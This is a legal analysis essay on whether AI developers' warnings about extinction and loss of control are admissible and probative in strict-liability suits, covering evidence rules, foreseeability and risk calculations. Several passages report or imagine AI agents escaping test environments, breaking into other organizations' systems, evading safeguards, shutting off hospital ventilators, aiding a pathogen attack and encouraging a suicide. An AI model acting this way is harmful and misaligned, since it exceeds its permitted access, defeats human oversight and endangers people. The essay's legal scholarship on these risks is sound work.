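### The word "extinction" in front of a jury

Under Rule 403 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a judge may exclude even relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. California's § 352 sets nearly the same test. The drafters of Rule 403 used "unfair prejudice" to describe the effect of evidence that tempts jurors to decide "on an improper basis", often an emotional one. Evidence isn't unfairly prejudicial merely because it damages the other side's case. The treatise section *§ 9.05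 Rule 403 "Balancing"* points out that a confession would otherwise be the most prejudicial evidence of all.

A developer would say that talk of extinction tempts jurors in this way. Jurors who have just heard a chief executive discuss the end of humanity may want to stop him, and they can only try to do so through a large verdict for someone who lost her savings. The developer may have an even stronger argument that the statements would take up time and confuse the jury. If the plaintiff plays Amodei's 25% estimate, Anthropic will want to call experts on where the number came from and why others disagree, and a trial about a damaged factory could become a debate about superintelligence.

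The plaintiff would answer that the company's own leaders chose the word, and that evidence of a grave risk will naturally sound alarming. A ruling against Meta in July 2026 supports this argument. Four states suing over teenagers' use of social media wanted to show jurors Meta's internal studies of its platforms' risks. According to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Meta's bid to shield moderation claims under Section 230* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to exclude the studies and wrote that the fact they "may be prejudicial to Meta does not make it excludable". The judge accepted that some examples might prove little and be unfairly prejudicial, and let Meta file a narrower request. She sits in the federal district that includes San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

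A state judge in Los Angeles made similar distinctions before another social media trial, barring graphic evidence but allowing evidence about bullying and usage (Dinzeo, 2026, *Judge bars graphic evidence, allows bullying, usage data*). Judges will probably treat AI developers' statements the same way, ruling on each quotation separately.

The drafters' notes to Rule 403, reprinted with the Federal Rules of Evidence (2013), advise judges to consider whether a jury instruction would prevent unfair prejudice and whether the party has other ways to prove the point. The second consideration could lead a judge to exclude the plaintiff's most vivid evidence. If she can show from the dry language of a system card that a model evades its safeguards, the judge has less reason to let jurors hear Altman say "lights out".

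The risk of prejudice matters much less where the judge decides whether the activity is abnormally dangerous, as judges do in most states. Courts assume that judges can discount an inflammatory phrase. For opioid cases to be tried without juries, the West Virginia Mass Litigation Panel planned to admit nearly all the evidence and consider motions to strike it at the end, a procedure it borrowed from a federal judge in San Francisco.

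An AI developer could ask the judge to hear the evidence on abnormal danger while the jury is out of the room. The jurors would then not hear about extinction before deciding whether the model caused the injury. This wouldn't work in a state such as Missouri, where the jury may make the final decision on abnormal danger. It also wouldn't work if the plaintiff claims negligence or seeks punitive damages, because the jurors then need to know what the company feared.

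### Safety measures after the harm

Rule 407 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* bars plaintiffs from using safety measures taken after an injury to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect, or the need for a warning. If a shop installs a handrail the day after a customer falls on its stairs, for example, she can't use the handrail to prove that the shop was careless. The drafters' notes in the 2010 edition of the rule give two reasons. The first is that a repair isn't necessarily an admission of fault. The notes quote a Victorian judge, Baron Bramwell, who rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The second and more important reason is that companies might delay repairs if plaintiffs could use them as evidence.

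The notes include "changes in company rules" among the protected measures, so a developer that tightens its safety framework after an incident can probably rely on Rule 407. A pause in training should qualify too. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in, it couldn't use OpenAI's plan, announced in August, to rewrite its safety rules as proof of negligence. But the drafters made clear in 1997 that the rule applies only to changes made after the injury at issue in the lawsuit, so someone injured by an OpenAI agent in October could use the August changes.

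Rule 407 doesn't mention abnormally dangerous activities, so a plaintiff claiming strict liability could argue that the rule doesn't apply to her claim. But evidence of a tightened framework may hurt her case, because it suggests that more care reduces the danger. The developer is more likely than she is to want jurors to hear about its new safeguards. In the Meta case, the states asked the judge to keep the company's recent policy changes out of the jury phase of the trial, and she denied the request as overbroad.

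In a negligence case, the plaintiff can introduce a later safeguard as evidence if the developer denies that the safeguard was feasible. In *Boeing Airplane Co. v. Brown* (1961), a suit over an alternator shaft blamed for a plane crash, a federal appeals court approved using a later design change to show that a safer design was possible. A defendant can avoid this use of the evidence by conceding feasibility. For an AI developer facing both negligence and strict liability claims, that concession helps against strict liability but hurts in negligence.

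California's § 1151 is narrower than the federal rule because it mentions only negligence and culpable conduct. The state Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it doesn't cover strict product liability, reasoning that a mass producer is unlikely to forgo safety improvements just to keep evidence of them from a jury. A 1997 amendment extended the federal rule to product defects. A plaintiff in a California state court could argue that *Ault*'s reasoning also applies to a developer with millions of users.

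#### Reports of what went wrong

An investigation doesn't make anything safer by itself, so Rule 407 probably doesn't cover an incident report. Federal courts have disagreed about whether investigations count as remedial measures, partly because the rule doesn't define the term. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), one appeals court held that a stress test after a helicopter crash wasn't a remedial measure. The same year, in *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles*, the appeals court that covers California treated a police department's internal investigation and disciplinary proceeding as remedial measures.

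A developer would argue that candid investigations deserve the same encouragement as repairs. That argument is weaker for incident reports that California's SB 53 requires, since the company has to file them anyway. Some federal courts have likewise declined to protect safety changes that a government agency ordered. With a document such as OpenAI's August report, the judge would most likely admit the account of how the agents got out and remove the parts about new safeguards.

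Under Texas Rule of Evidence 407, a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect in its product is admissible to prove the defect. If the court accepts that an AI model is a product, a plaintiff may be able to use a developer's email warning Texas customers about a dangerous flaw as evidence of that flaw.

### Statements made to persuade the government

Developers have given some of their warnings to legislators, often while asking for or opposing new laws. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, courts generally won't hold a defendant liable for exercising that right.

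In *United Mine Workers of America v. Pennington* (1965), a small coal company claimed that the miners' union and the large coal operators had conspired to drive firms like it out of business. Part of the alleged scheme was to persuade the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for suppliers of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this lobbying didn't violate antitrust law, even if its purpose was to eliminate competitors. It reversed a verdict against the union because the trial judge hadn't told the jury this. But it added in a footnote that a judge could still admit the lobbying as evidence of the "purpose and character" of the conduct on trial, if it was "probative and not unduly prejudicial".

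An AI developer would argue that if a plaintiff can quote its testimony to Congress, the next company will tell Congress less. Lawyers who defend manufacturers have made similar arguments for years. Prost, Anderson and colleagues argue in *The Mounting Attacks on Company Sponsored Science, Speech, and Experts* that petitioning the government shouldn't be a basis for civil liability in product suits. ArentFox Schiff's *How Manufacturers Can Protect Their Lobbying Efforts With the Noerr-Pennington Doctrine* cites *Eiser v. Brown & Williamson* (2005), a Philadelphia tobacco case, as one in which the doctrine kept lobbying evidence out.

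*Eiser* looks like an exception. In *City of Huntington v. AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation* (2021), opioid distributors asked a federal judge in West Virginia to exclude evidence of their trade association's lobbying, court briefs and publicity campaign. The judge refused, writing that courts had not used the doctrine to bar otherwise admissible evidence. The plaintiffs argued that the distributors must have understood their legal duties because they had tried to change them, and the judge agreed that the lobbying was relevant to that question. He also quoted a ruling from the litigation over General Motors' ignition switches, in which the judge preferred careful jury instructions to exclusion. By the same reasoning, a developer that asks senators for mandatory testing because its models might escape control shows that it knew of the risk.

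Many of the statements about extinction aren't petitioning. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2004), a federal judge in Washington, D.C., described tobacco companies' press releases as attempts to influence the public, not officials. She left for trial whether their chief executives' 1994 testimony to Congress was petitioning. Podcast interviews and an S-1 are closer to the press releases. Amodei's September 2026 essay is harder to classify, because he called for international cooperation, and in the original *Noerr* case the Supreme Court protected a publicity campaign that railroads had run to win laws against truckers.

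The developer has a better chance if it combines the doctrine with the argument about prejudice. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1987), a tobacco case, a federal judge in New Jersey declined to exclude lobbying evidence before trial and said he would weigh its value against its unfairness once he saw it. He noted that another court had suggested presuming such evidence prejudicial, but he thought the presumption inappropriate because the plaintiff accused the companies of misleading Congress. A developer that gave Congress an honest warning could ask the court to apply the presumption.

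The plaintiff's need for the testimony will probably decide whether the court admits it, and the more she needs it, the less likely the court is to let it in. Lewyn (1989), in *The Admissibility of Evidence Protected by Noerr-Pennington*, observed that in antitrust cases courts were most likely to admit petitioning evidence where it was superfluous. Jurors do hear such evidence, though. At the Los Angeles social media trial in February 2026, Mark Zuckerberg answered questions about his congressional testimony, according to Education Week's *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026).

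### California's anti-SLAPP law

California lets defendants ask a court to strike certain lawsuits early, to stop people from using litigation to silence critics. Lawyers call these suits SLAPPs, for "strategic lawsuits against public participation". The defendant first has to show that a claim arises from its speech or petitioning on a public issue. The plaintiff then has to show, usually without discovery, that the claim has at least minimal merit, and she may owe the defendant's legal fees if she fails. The danger of AI is plainly a public issue, so a developer might try this if the complaint quotes many of its chief executive's speeches.

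A developer that moves to strike a claim because it relies on the developer's statements should lose if the claim is for an injury that its model caused. In *Park v. Board of Trustees of the California State University* (2017), an assistant professor of Korean origin sued for discrimination after his university denied him tenure. The university moved to strike the claim, arguing that its decision came out of protected discussions. The California Supreme Court held that a judge may strike a claim only if the speech "itself is the wrong complained of, and not just evidence of liability". Park was suing over the denial of tenure, not over the discussions that led to it.

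*Jespersen v. Zubiate-Beauchamp* (2003), an earlier case that the court discussed in *Park*, is even closer to a suit that relies on admissions. Two lawyers had filed a declaration admitting misconduct in their clients' case. When the clients sued for malpractice, the lawyers argued that the suit arose from the declaration, which was protected. The appeals court disagreed, because the clients were suing over the misconduct and the declaration was only evidence of it. An injured person who quotes Hubinger or the S-1 is in the same position.

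The developer has a better chance against a claim that treats the statement itself as the wrong, for example a claim that it deceived the public by playing down the danger. The developer might also argue that releasing a model is speech, and if a court agreed, even an injury claim would be vulnerable. Judges can also remove individual allegations and let the rest of a claim proceed. In a professor's suit against his university, the California Court of Appeal (2019) held that the defamation claim did arise from protected speech, but let his retaliation claim proceed with one allegation removed. A plaintiff can reduce the risk by stating in her complaint that she seeks damages for what the model did and quotes the developer only to prove the danger.

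### Facts about a whole activity

A judge who rules that an activity is abnormally dangerous makes law for everyone in the state who carries it on. Lawyers therefore distinguish adjudicative facts, which concern the parties (such as whether this agent shut down this ventilator), from legislative facts, the general facts a court relies on when it makes law (such as whether anyone can reliably control such agents). Federal Rule of Evidence 201 restricts which adjudicative facts a judge may accept without proof, but it does not limit legislative facts. For those, a judge may read published research, government reports and briefs from outsiders, even if no witness introduced them at trial.

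Judges already do this in abnormal-danger cases. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability on the shipper of a toxic chemical that had leaked from a tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner cited a published ranking that placed the chemical 53rd by volume among the hazardous materials that railroads carry. He worried that the plaintiff's theory would make shippers of the 52 materials ranked above it strictly liable.

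If a judge treats the danger of frontier AI development as a legislative fact, most of the objections to the developers' statements carry little weight on that question. A plaintiff suing Meta couldn't offer Anthropic's S-1 to the jury as proof of the danger, but she could cite it, along with the 2023 extinction statement and surveys of researchers, in a brief asking the judge to class the activity as abnormally dangerous. Meta could file its own studies in reply without calling the people who wrote them to testify, so the plaintiff might never get to cross-examine those people. The judge could also rely on a mistaken article that neither side had seen. Both sides should ask the judge to disclose any outside material before ruling.

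No court appears to have decided whether the dangers of frontier AI are legislative facts. The answer, like relevance, may depend on how the plaintiff defines the activity. If the activity is "developing frontier AI," the question concerns an industry, and a judge can learn about an industry from published sources. But a plaintiff who defines it as "releasing this model with these safeguards" would have to prove with admissible evidence that what one company did was dangerous.

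## Using the statements to prove that the danger was foreseeable

Section 20 of the Third Restatement requires a "foreseeable" risk, and the developers' statements are better evidence for this part of the test than for any other. A developer can hardly claim that nobody there had thought of the danger if its chief executive has discussed catastrophe on stage and its prospectus describes it to investors. The two sides will argue about what exactly the developer foresaw. A warning that AI could escape human control doesn't obviously cover a case in which an agent switched off a patient's ventilator.

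### Knowing of a danger and being expected to know of it

The text of § 20 doesn't require a defendant to have known of the risk, because "foreseeable" ordinarily also covers what a person should have anticipated. The drafters required more for animals in § 23. As Simons explains, a dog's owner is strictly liable under that section only if he knew that this particular dog was abnormally dangerous, or had reason to know it from facts he already had. Given that contrast, a plaintiff suing an AI developer could rely on published research that the company should have read, even if nobody there had read it.

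It still helps the plaintiff if the defendant actually knew of the risk. According to a comment on § 20 that Simons quotes, such a defendant is "deliberately engaging in risk-creating activity for the sake of the defendant's own ...".

Simons distrusts arguments that rest on knowledge alone, citing another comment in the same Restatement. A firm with ten thousand delivery trucks knows that some will hit people, but it knows this because it has so many trucks, and the knowledge doesn't make driving them wrongful. A developer with a vast number of users could make the same argument about injuries from ordinary mistakes, but it would have more trouble making it about a warning that the technology itself may become uncontrollable.

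Some commentators read a foreseeability requirement into the Second Restatement's factors as well. In California, which uses that version, a defendant can be liable without "actual knowledge of the true extent of the danger", according to *Garcia v. Estate of Norton* (1986). An AI developer there couldn't defend itself by showing that it had underestimated the danger.

### The radium case

The most useful precedent on a company's own knowledge is *T&E Industries, Inc. v. Safety Light Corporation* (1991), a Supreme Court of New Jersey case involving luminous paint.

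From about 1917 to 1926, the United States Radium Corporation extracted radium from ore at a plant in Orange, New Jersey, and used some of it to make glowing paint for watches and instrument dials. The process recovered only 80% of the radium. The rest stayed in the solid waste, called tailings, which the company dumped on vacant parts of its lot. Radium decays into radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer when inhaled.

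In 1943 the company sold the site to Arpin, a plastics manufacturer, which did not know about the hazard and built an extension on top of the tailings. T&E Industries, which made electronic components, began leasing the plant in 1969 and bought it in 1974. In 1979 a state inspector found high radiation there, and the worst of it was in Arpin's extension. T&E moved out and sued Safety Light and other successors of the radium company.

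Safety Light argued that its predecessor couldn't have known about the danger. Scientists didn't generally accept that radon causes lung cancer until the 1960s, and they recognized the problem with tailings only later in that decade. Safety Light said strict liability should apply only if the company had known in 1926 about the specific danger of discarded tailings, since a business can't weigh or spread the cost of a risk it doesn't know about. The trial judge agreed that strict liability required knowledge of the danger at the time, and he dismissed that claim. A jury then found the company negligent for failing to warn T&E before the 1974 purchase, but the judge set the verdict aside under the old rule that a buyer of land takes it as he finds it.

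There was evidence that people at the company knew of the danger. Florence Wall, an employee who measured the ore's radioactivity in 1917, wore a full-length apron lined with lead. When radium lodged under the fingernail of the company's president, Dr. Von Sochocky, he cut off his fingertip. Workers who painted the dials sharpened their brushes in their mouths, and the company posted warnings against this. Many of these workers eventually developed cancer.

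More evidence accumulated between 1926, when processing in Orange stopped, and the sale in 1943. A medical journal published an article on lung cancer in miners who inhaled radon. In 1941 the Department of Commerce issued a safety handbook with a similar warning, and a representative of the radium company sat on the committee that prepared it. In 1943 the company's president wrote to the War Department to try to renegotiate a contract. He said there was "no exact formula" for predicting how much injury a given exposure would cause, but he admitted that "a hazard does exist" and described employees who had died of it.

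The Supreme Court of New Jersey held Safety Light strictly liable. It declined to decide whether strict liability requires knowledge, though it said that such a requirement seemed to belong to negligence. Even if knowledge was required, the court reasoned, it was enough that the company should have known of the risk. The court rejected the argument about tailings, which assumed that radium's power to harm "miraculously disappeared" once it reached the corner of a vacant lot. It said that anyone in so hazardous a business "should realize the potential for harm in every aspect of that dangerous business".

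A plaintiff suing an AI developer would want to quote that last sentence. She could also point out that the court treated the president's letter as proof of knowledge even though he wrote it to get better terms from the government, much as Anthropic wrote its S-1 to sell shares.

The case also helps the plaintiff on timing. The dumping ended in 1926, but the court counted what the company learned up to the sale in 1943. By analogy, a warning that a developer published after releasing a model but before the model hurt someone could count against the developer. The developer's position is arguably weaker than the radium company's, because it can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers. A developer that has let the public download a model's weights can't do that, and would argue that only its knowledge at release should matter.

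The developer still has some room to argue after *T&E*, because other states needn't follow it and New Jersey's judges had already struggled with unknown dangers in product suits. ELR's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Prods. Corp* summarizes a 1982 ruling that asbestos makers were liable for failing to warn of dangers even if science could not have discovered them. Two years later, in a suit over an antibiotic that discolored a child's teeth, the same court limited that ruling to its circumstances (LSU Law Center's *Feldman v. Lederle* reprints the opinion). A developer might hope for similar leniency by arguing that nobody could have known about the risk, but its public warnings make that hard to defend.

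The developer's better answer is that the radium company learned of the danger from its employees' deaths, while most of the extinction warnings are predictions about systems that don't exist yet. A court persuaded by the evidence from the dial painters might find a chief executive's guess much less persuasive.

### "Loss of control" against "this failure"

Abungu (2026) predicts in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that in lawsuits over AI agents, the plaintiff will describe the risk in general terms, while the developer will describe the exact chain of events that led to the injury and call it too novel for anyone to have expected. If the plaintiff's description prevails, the harm was foreseeable because the developer had warned that its systems might act against people's wishes. Under the developer's description, almost nothing an AI agent does would be foreseeable, since agents are valuable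 partly because they find solutions that nobody programmed.

Abungu favors defining foreseeable harm broadly. He would have courts treat it as foreseeable that autonomous agents can cause physical injury through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, at least when deciding whether a developer owed anyone a duty of care. Courts would consider the detailed facts later, when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether its carelessness was closely enough connected to the injury. According to Abungu, Gabriel Weil wants judges to ask whether a developer could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, and Maarten Herbosch would have them ask about the category of harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it is unclear how courts will decide.

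All of these proposals were written mainly for negligence cases. The case for a general description is stronger under § 20, where "foreseeable" describes the risk that an activity creates, regardless of who gets hurt. A judge deciding whether blasting is abnormally dangerous doesn't ask whether the blaster could have predicted which window would break.

A description can also be too general to prove anything. "AI may do harm" is true, but so is "dogs may bite", as Simons remarks, and the common law doesn't hold a dog's owner strictly liable unless the owner knows that the particular dog is dangerous. But someone who keeps a tame bear is strictly liable if it mauls a person, however gentle it had seemed, because bears are dangerous as a class.

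The two sides will in effect be arguing over whether a frontier model is more like a bear, which the law treats as dangerous because of its species, or a dog, whose owner generally must have had reason to know that the particular animal was dangerous. The developers' broadest warnings suggest a bear, because they are about what advanced AI is likely to do whoever builds it. A system card supports the plaintiff even if the judge accepts the comparison to a dog, because it records what testers saw one model do. On this point, a description of a model bypassing its restrictions is therefore more useful to the plaintiff than an estimate of the probability of extinction.

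I expect judges to require that the developer could have foreseen something more specific than AI danger in general but less specific than the exact incident, probably the mechanism of the harm. A developer that has warned that its agents might break out of test environments and enter other people's systems shouldn't avoid liability by showing that it never thought of the particular hospital or software flaw involved. If it warned only that AI might end the world, the plaintiff has to use other evidence to prove that the mechanism was foreseeable.

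### What an admission of ignorance proves

Developers also say that they don't fully understand what they have built. Henson, who argues for strict liability, compares AI with nuclear energy, whose creators also acknowledged an enormous capacity for harm that they did not fully understand. On this view, a company that releases a system whose behavior it can't predict has foreseen the relevant danger, which is that the system may do harm in ways nobody planned for.

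Rane gives the argument a firmer basis in *The Foreseeability Paradox*. People can't instinctively predict harmful AI behavior, because it often differs from human behavior in unexpected ways. Developers, unlike their customers, know to expect surprises, so what anyone can foresee depends largely on how hard developers look for them. Rane adds that developers currently have little incentive to look. Abungu goes further and blames the opacity of AI systems on design choices, since developers often put performance ahead of interpretability.

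The obvious objection is that "we don't know what it will do" isn't a prediction. If it were enough to make a risk foreseeable, every new technology would create a foreseeable risk as soon as its inventor admitted to being puzzled by it, and the word "foreseeable" would exclude nothing. The objection is strong against a statement that only admits ignorance, and so against Henson's argument if a plaintiff makes it under § 20.

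The radium president's letter suggests that a defendant can foresee a danger without knowing how much harm it will cause, when, or exactly how, as long as the defendant knows there is a danger. The president didn't know how much injury a given exposure would cause, but he knew what kind of injury to expect, and the court counted the letter as knowledge. By that reasoning, Marks's remark that nothing can "robustly align" AI systems supports the plaintiff, because he tied it to models that had already broken into real companies. Anthropic's admission in its S-1 that it may be unable to assess risks if capabilities outrun its safety measures also supports the plaintiff, though less clearly, because it doesn't name the risks.

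The "should have known" standard also addresses Rane's worry about incentives. If only actual knowledge counted, a developer could reduce its liability by running fewer tests. A court that asks what reasonable testing would have found removes that incentive.

### The kind of harm that counts

Foreseeing a danger isn't enough if the plaintiff suffered some other harm. Under § 519(2) of the Second Restatement, which Kansas Courts reproduce, strict liability covers only "the kind of harm the possibility of which makes the activity abnormally dangerous". The drafters' illustration, which Simons quotes, is a bear that escapes and falls asleep on a highway. If a careful driver hits it in the dark, the owner isn't strictly liable, because bears are considered dangerous for their claws and teeth, not because they might block a road. The Third Restatement has a similar general rule.

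The harm doesn't always have to match the danger exactly. T&E didn't sue over anyone's cancer, and Safety Light's expert insisted that T&E's employees had never been in danger. But T&E had left its contaminated building because of the threat to health, and the court held that this was the kind of harm required.

A developer will argue that its warning about extinction didn't make one patient's death foreseeable, because the two are different kinds of harm. The plaintiff will reply that they differ only in size, like a cracked wall and a collapsed house caused by blasting. This argument works if the same mechanism could cause both harms, but not if all they have in common is that someone died.

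Strict liability also depends on who the victim is. Under § 24(a) of the Third Restatement, it doesn't protect a person who came into contact with the activity to get some benefit from it. If a zoo's tiger escapes and injures a neighbor, the neighbor has a strict liability claim, but a visitor injured inside the zoo has to prove negligence.

#### An agent breaks into a hospital network

Suppose an agent escapes from a developer's test, breaks into a hospital's network and changes settings on the computers that monitor patients, two of whom die. The statements would be most useful in a case like this, because the S-1's account of a model that changed the settings on another organization's system, OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in and Marks's thread all describe the same mechanism. Each would be evidence of the danger only against the speaker's company.

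OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity is weaker evidence. It shows that the model could break into a hospital, but not that it would do so unasked. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is about future superintelligence, and neither the 2023 extinction statement nor Amodei's 25% describes how the harm would happen. A plaintiff might still use these statements as background but doesn't need them to make the case.

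The developer would point out that nobody died in the earlier incidents and stolen data is not a physical harm. The plaintiff would answer that anyone who knows an agent may change settings on strangers' machines should realize that some of those machines keep people alive. The patients had no dealings with the agent, so § 24(a) does not bar the claim.

The result changes if the hospital chose the agent. Abungu imagines an agent that schedules surgery and wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. A warning about escape doesn't match that death, because the agent never escaped and its mistake was one a human clerk could have made. The developer could also argue under § 24(a) that the patient was benefiting from the hospital's system, though a patient who had never heard of the system could fairly dispute that.

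#### A user makes a pathogen with a model's help

In this case, the harm matches the warnings almost exactly. Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, so it could not plausibly say that it had never imagined a user poisoning a city's commuters with a known pathogen. Warnings about AI escaping human control also describe mass death, but they don't match this harm because the model did what its user wanted. Altman's 2015 comparison of AI with an engineered virus doesn't match either, since he wasn't saying that AI would lead to such a virus.

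The plaintiff's difficulty is that § 20 may exclude the poisoner's deliberate misuse. According to vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016), the Second Restatement still imposes strict liability when other people act negligently or even recklessly, but its drafters took no position on intentional acts.

Courts have ruled both ways on liability for harm caused by other people's crimes. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, a federal court in New Jersey dismissed claims against companies whose fertilizer had gone into the bomb. CLM's *New Jersey Product Liability Resources* cites the case as an example of a clearly unforeseen use. However, the fertilizer makers had not published a policy on customers who might build bombs. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Insurance* (1978), Alaska's Supreme Court imposed strict liability after thieves blew up an explosives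 magazine near Anchorage. The opinion, available on Justia, notes that the first Restatement's comments treated storing explosives as ultrahazardous in itself.

A developer whose unreleased model was stolen would look somewhat like the operator of that magazine. One that sold access to an ordinary customer looks more like the fertilizer makers, except that the developer had predicted the misuse in writing.

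#### A chatbot encourages a suicide

The extinction statements are nearly useless in a lawsuit over a chatbot that encouraged a despairing user to kill himself. That harm is physical, but nobody had it in mind when warning about superintelligence or engineered plagues. Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go badly is vague enough to include it, but a judge would probably hold that vagueness against the plaintiff.

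Google's threshold for harmful manipulation is the nearest match among the published policies, but it is a poor one because Google's thresholds concern severe harm on a large scale. Anthropic's warning to investors about claims for bodily injury covers the result but gives little detail on how a conversation could lead to it. Section 24(a) is also a problem because the user was talking to the chatbot for his own benefit, like the visitor to the zoo.

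His family would do better to sue for negligence or product liability and to rely on different evidence, such as earlier complaints about similar conversations or the developer's own tests of how its model responds to people in distress. In New Jersey, for example, a plaintiff claiming a design defect need not prove that the maker knew the accident "could happen as it did", according to the jury instruction published by New Jersey Courts. The jury assumes that the maker knew and decides whether selling the product in that form was still reasonable. Opening the complaint with human extinction would invite the developer to spend the trial explaining how different that is from what happened to their son.

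## Using the statements to prove a highly significant risk that care cannot remove

A plaintiff who has shown that a developer foresaw its agents breaking into strangers' computers must still prove the harder part of § 20, that the risk is highly significant even when everyone takes reasonable care. The developers' statements help less with this. A chief executive can sincerely estimate the size of a danger and be wrong by orders of magnitude, and he probably didn't say what precautions he was assuming.

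### How likelihood and severity combine

According to the drafters' comments to § 20, the significance of a risk depends on both the likelihood and the severity of the harm, so more of one can make up for less of the other. The comments to the older § 520 give the example of a nuclear explosion, where the possible harm is so large that an activity can be abnormally dangerous even though the harm is comparatively unlikely. Another comment to § 520, which Simons quotes, makes strict liability depend on whether the risk is unusual enough, "either because of its magnitude or because of the circumstances surrounding it". None of these comments gives a formula or a minimum probability.

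Judge Posner's opinion in *Indiana Harbor*, the tank car case, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, shows how a court might weigh likelihood and severity. His model case for strict liability is *Guille v. Swan* (1822), in which a balloonist accidentally landed in a New York vegetable garden and the crowd that ran to help him trampled the vegetables. Posner considered the harm the balloon could have done by crashing into the crowd, as well as the damage to the vegetables. A plaintiff suing an AI developer over a modest loss would want the same treatment. But in Posner's account the balloon accident was also likely, and nobody can say that about human extinction, so she has to rely on the comment about nuclear explosions.

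### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. They start from a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, roughly the estimate Hubinger gave in September 2026.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction in a given year | The same every year for ten years | 1.05% |
| One developer's part of it | A fifth | 0.21% |
| What remains despite reasonable care | Half | About 0.1% |
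| Expected deaths per year | 8 billion people | About 8 million |
| The same, for a skeptical judge | Divide by 1,000 | About 8,000 |

The yearly figure is slightly more than 1% because each year's risk applies only if humanity survived the years before. "Expected deaths" is an average over all the ways the year could go. Nobody dies in nearly all of them, but everyone dies in about one in a thousand.

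The skeptical judge's last line corresponds to a one-in-a-million chance of extinction per year, which still means 8,000 expected deaths a year. US regulators value a life at $10 million, which makes the expected loss $80 billion a year. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil put the largest insurance policies now available at around $10 billion.

The number of people at stake is so large that ordinary reductions in the estimate hardly matter. If a developer persuaded the judge that its part of the risk is a twentieth rather than a fifth, about 2 million expected deaths a year would remain. If it showed instead that reasonable care removes 99% of its fifth, about 80,000 would remain. To get below 100 a year, the judge would have to divide the 8 million by more than 80,000. So the developer gains little by arguing that 10% is too high, and needs the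 judge to find that the figure is not evidence at all.

A careful judge will want a reason to believe an estimated probability of extinction before multiplying it by 8 billion lives. If a sincere fear of extinction were enough, a physics experiment could count as abnormally dangerous because someone put the annual odds of it causing extinction at one in a million. People can't intuitively tell one in a million from one in a billion, though the second gives only eight expected deaths a year.

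### Whether the percentages deserve any weight

An expert witness who told a federal court that the chance of extinction was 10% would have to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and a reliable method. If her method was intuition, the judge would probably not let her testify. The same estimate from an AI company's executive is admissible even if it rests on intuition, because it is the company's own statement and the other side is offering it. Admitting the percentage as evidence therefore does not show that it is reliable.

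Amodei's range is a reason for doubt. He gave 10–25% in October 2023 and again in June 2026, although AI systems had become far more capable in between and researchers had learned a good deal about how they misbehave. The range seems more likely to express a settled level of worry, which new evidence doesn't much affect, than good and bad news that happened to cancel out. The plaintiff also can't use Amodei's number in the calculation, because it has no time period and isn't limited to extinction.

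Hubinger's estimate does cover a fixed period of ten years, but the table spreads the risk evenly across it. He thinks the risk from present models is low and that the danger comes later. If only a hundredth of the ten-year risk falls in the current year, the calculation gives about 800,000 expected deaths instead of 8 million, which is still enormous. The developer's better objection is that the hundredth is invented. Hubinger never said how much of his 10% comes from the model that hurt the plaintiff, and he may think almost none of it does.

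The one-fifth share is no more certain. It comes from the number of developers in the nonprofits' lawsuit, and a developer might claim that its true share is zero because its rivals would build the same systems without it. A court shouldn't accept that, just as it wouldn't excuse a blaster because another firm would have taken the contract. Amodei's argument that Anthropic lowers the overall probability is more interesting, because if he is right, the company makes the world safer. But § 20 concerns the risk that the activity creates, and storing explosives to fight wildfires creates a risk of explosion even if it saves lives on balance.

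Weil told AXRP that at the damages stage of a trial he would ask what the people who trained and deployed the system should have thought its risk was, rather than the "global probability" that AI causes extinction. He said the way the system failed can help answer that question, though jurors shouldn't read too much into one failure. On this approach, an internal risk assessment of one model is stronger evidence than interviews about p(doom).

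Environmental Law Reporter (1986) summarizes a suit over radioactive emissions in which the court accepted that the nuclear industry might be ultrahazardous but rejected the plaintiffs' claim for an increased likelihood of cancer, because that claim rested on mathematical probabilities of a future injury. The ruling concerned what the plaintiffs could recover, so it doesn't stop anyone from using a probability to show that an activity is dangerous. But it suggests that a judge who accepted the 10% figure would still not award a plaintiff damages for being exposed to that risk.

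The percentages have some value as evidence. The speakers have seen unreleased models and internal test results, and they have a financial interest in reassuring customers and regulators (though talk of world-changing power may also impress investors). Their estimates make it hard for a developer to argue that only outsiders and cranks take extinction seriously. A judge could reasonably find that well-informed insiders consider extinction a real possibility, without adopting any particular number. Whether that possibility amounts to a "highly significant risk" is then mostly a question of law, on which the plaintiff can cite the comment about nuclear explosions.

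### What reasonable care leaves behind

The least supported number in the table is the half of the risk that remains despite reasonable care, because none of the executives who gave a percentage said how much of that risk careful development would remove.

The Restatements have worded this requirement differently. The first, from 1938, covered activities whose risk "cannot be eliminated by the exercise of the utmost care" (quoted in the *Yukon* opinion on Justia). The Second replaced utmost care with reasonable care, which helps plaintiffs because reasonable care removes less danger. The Third requires that the risk remain highly significant even when all actors take reasonable care.

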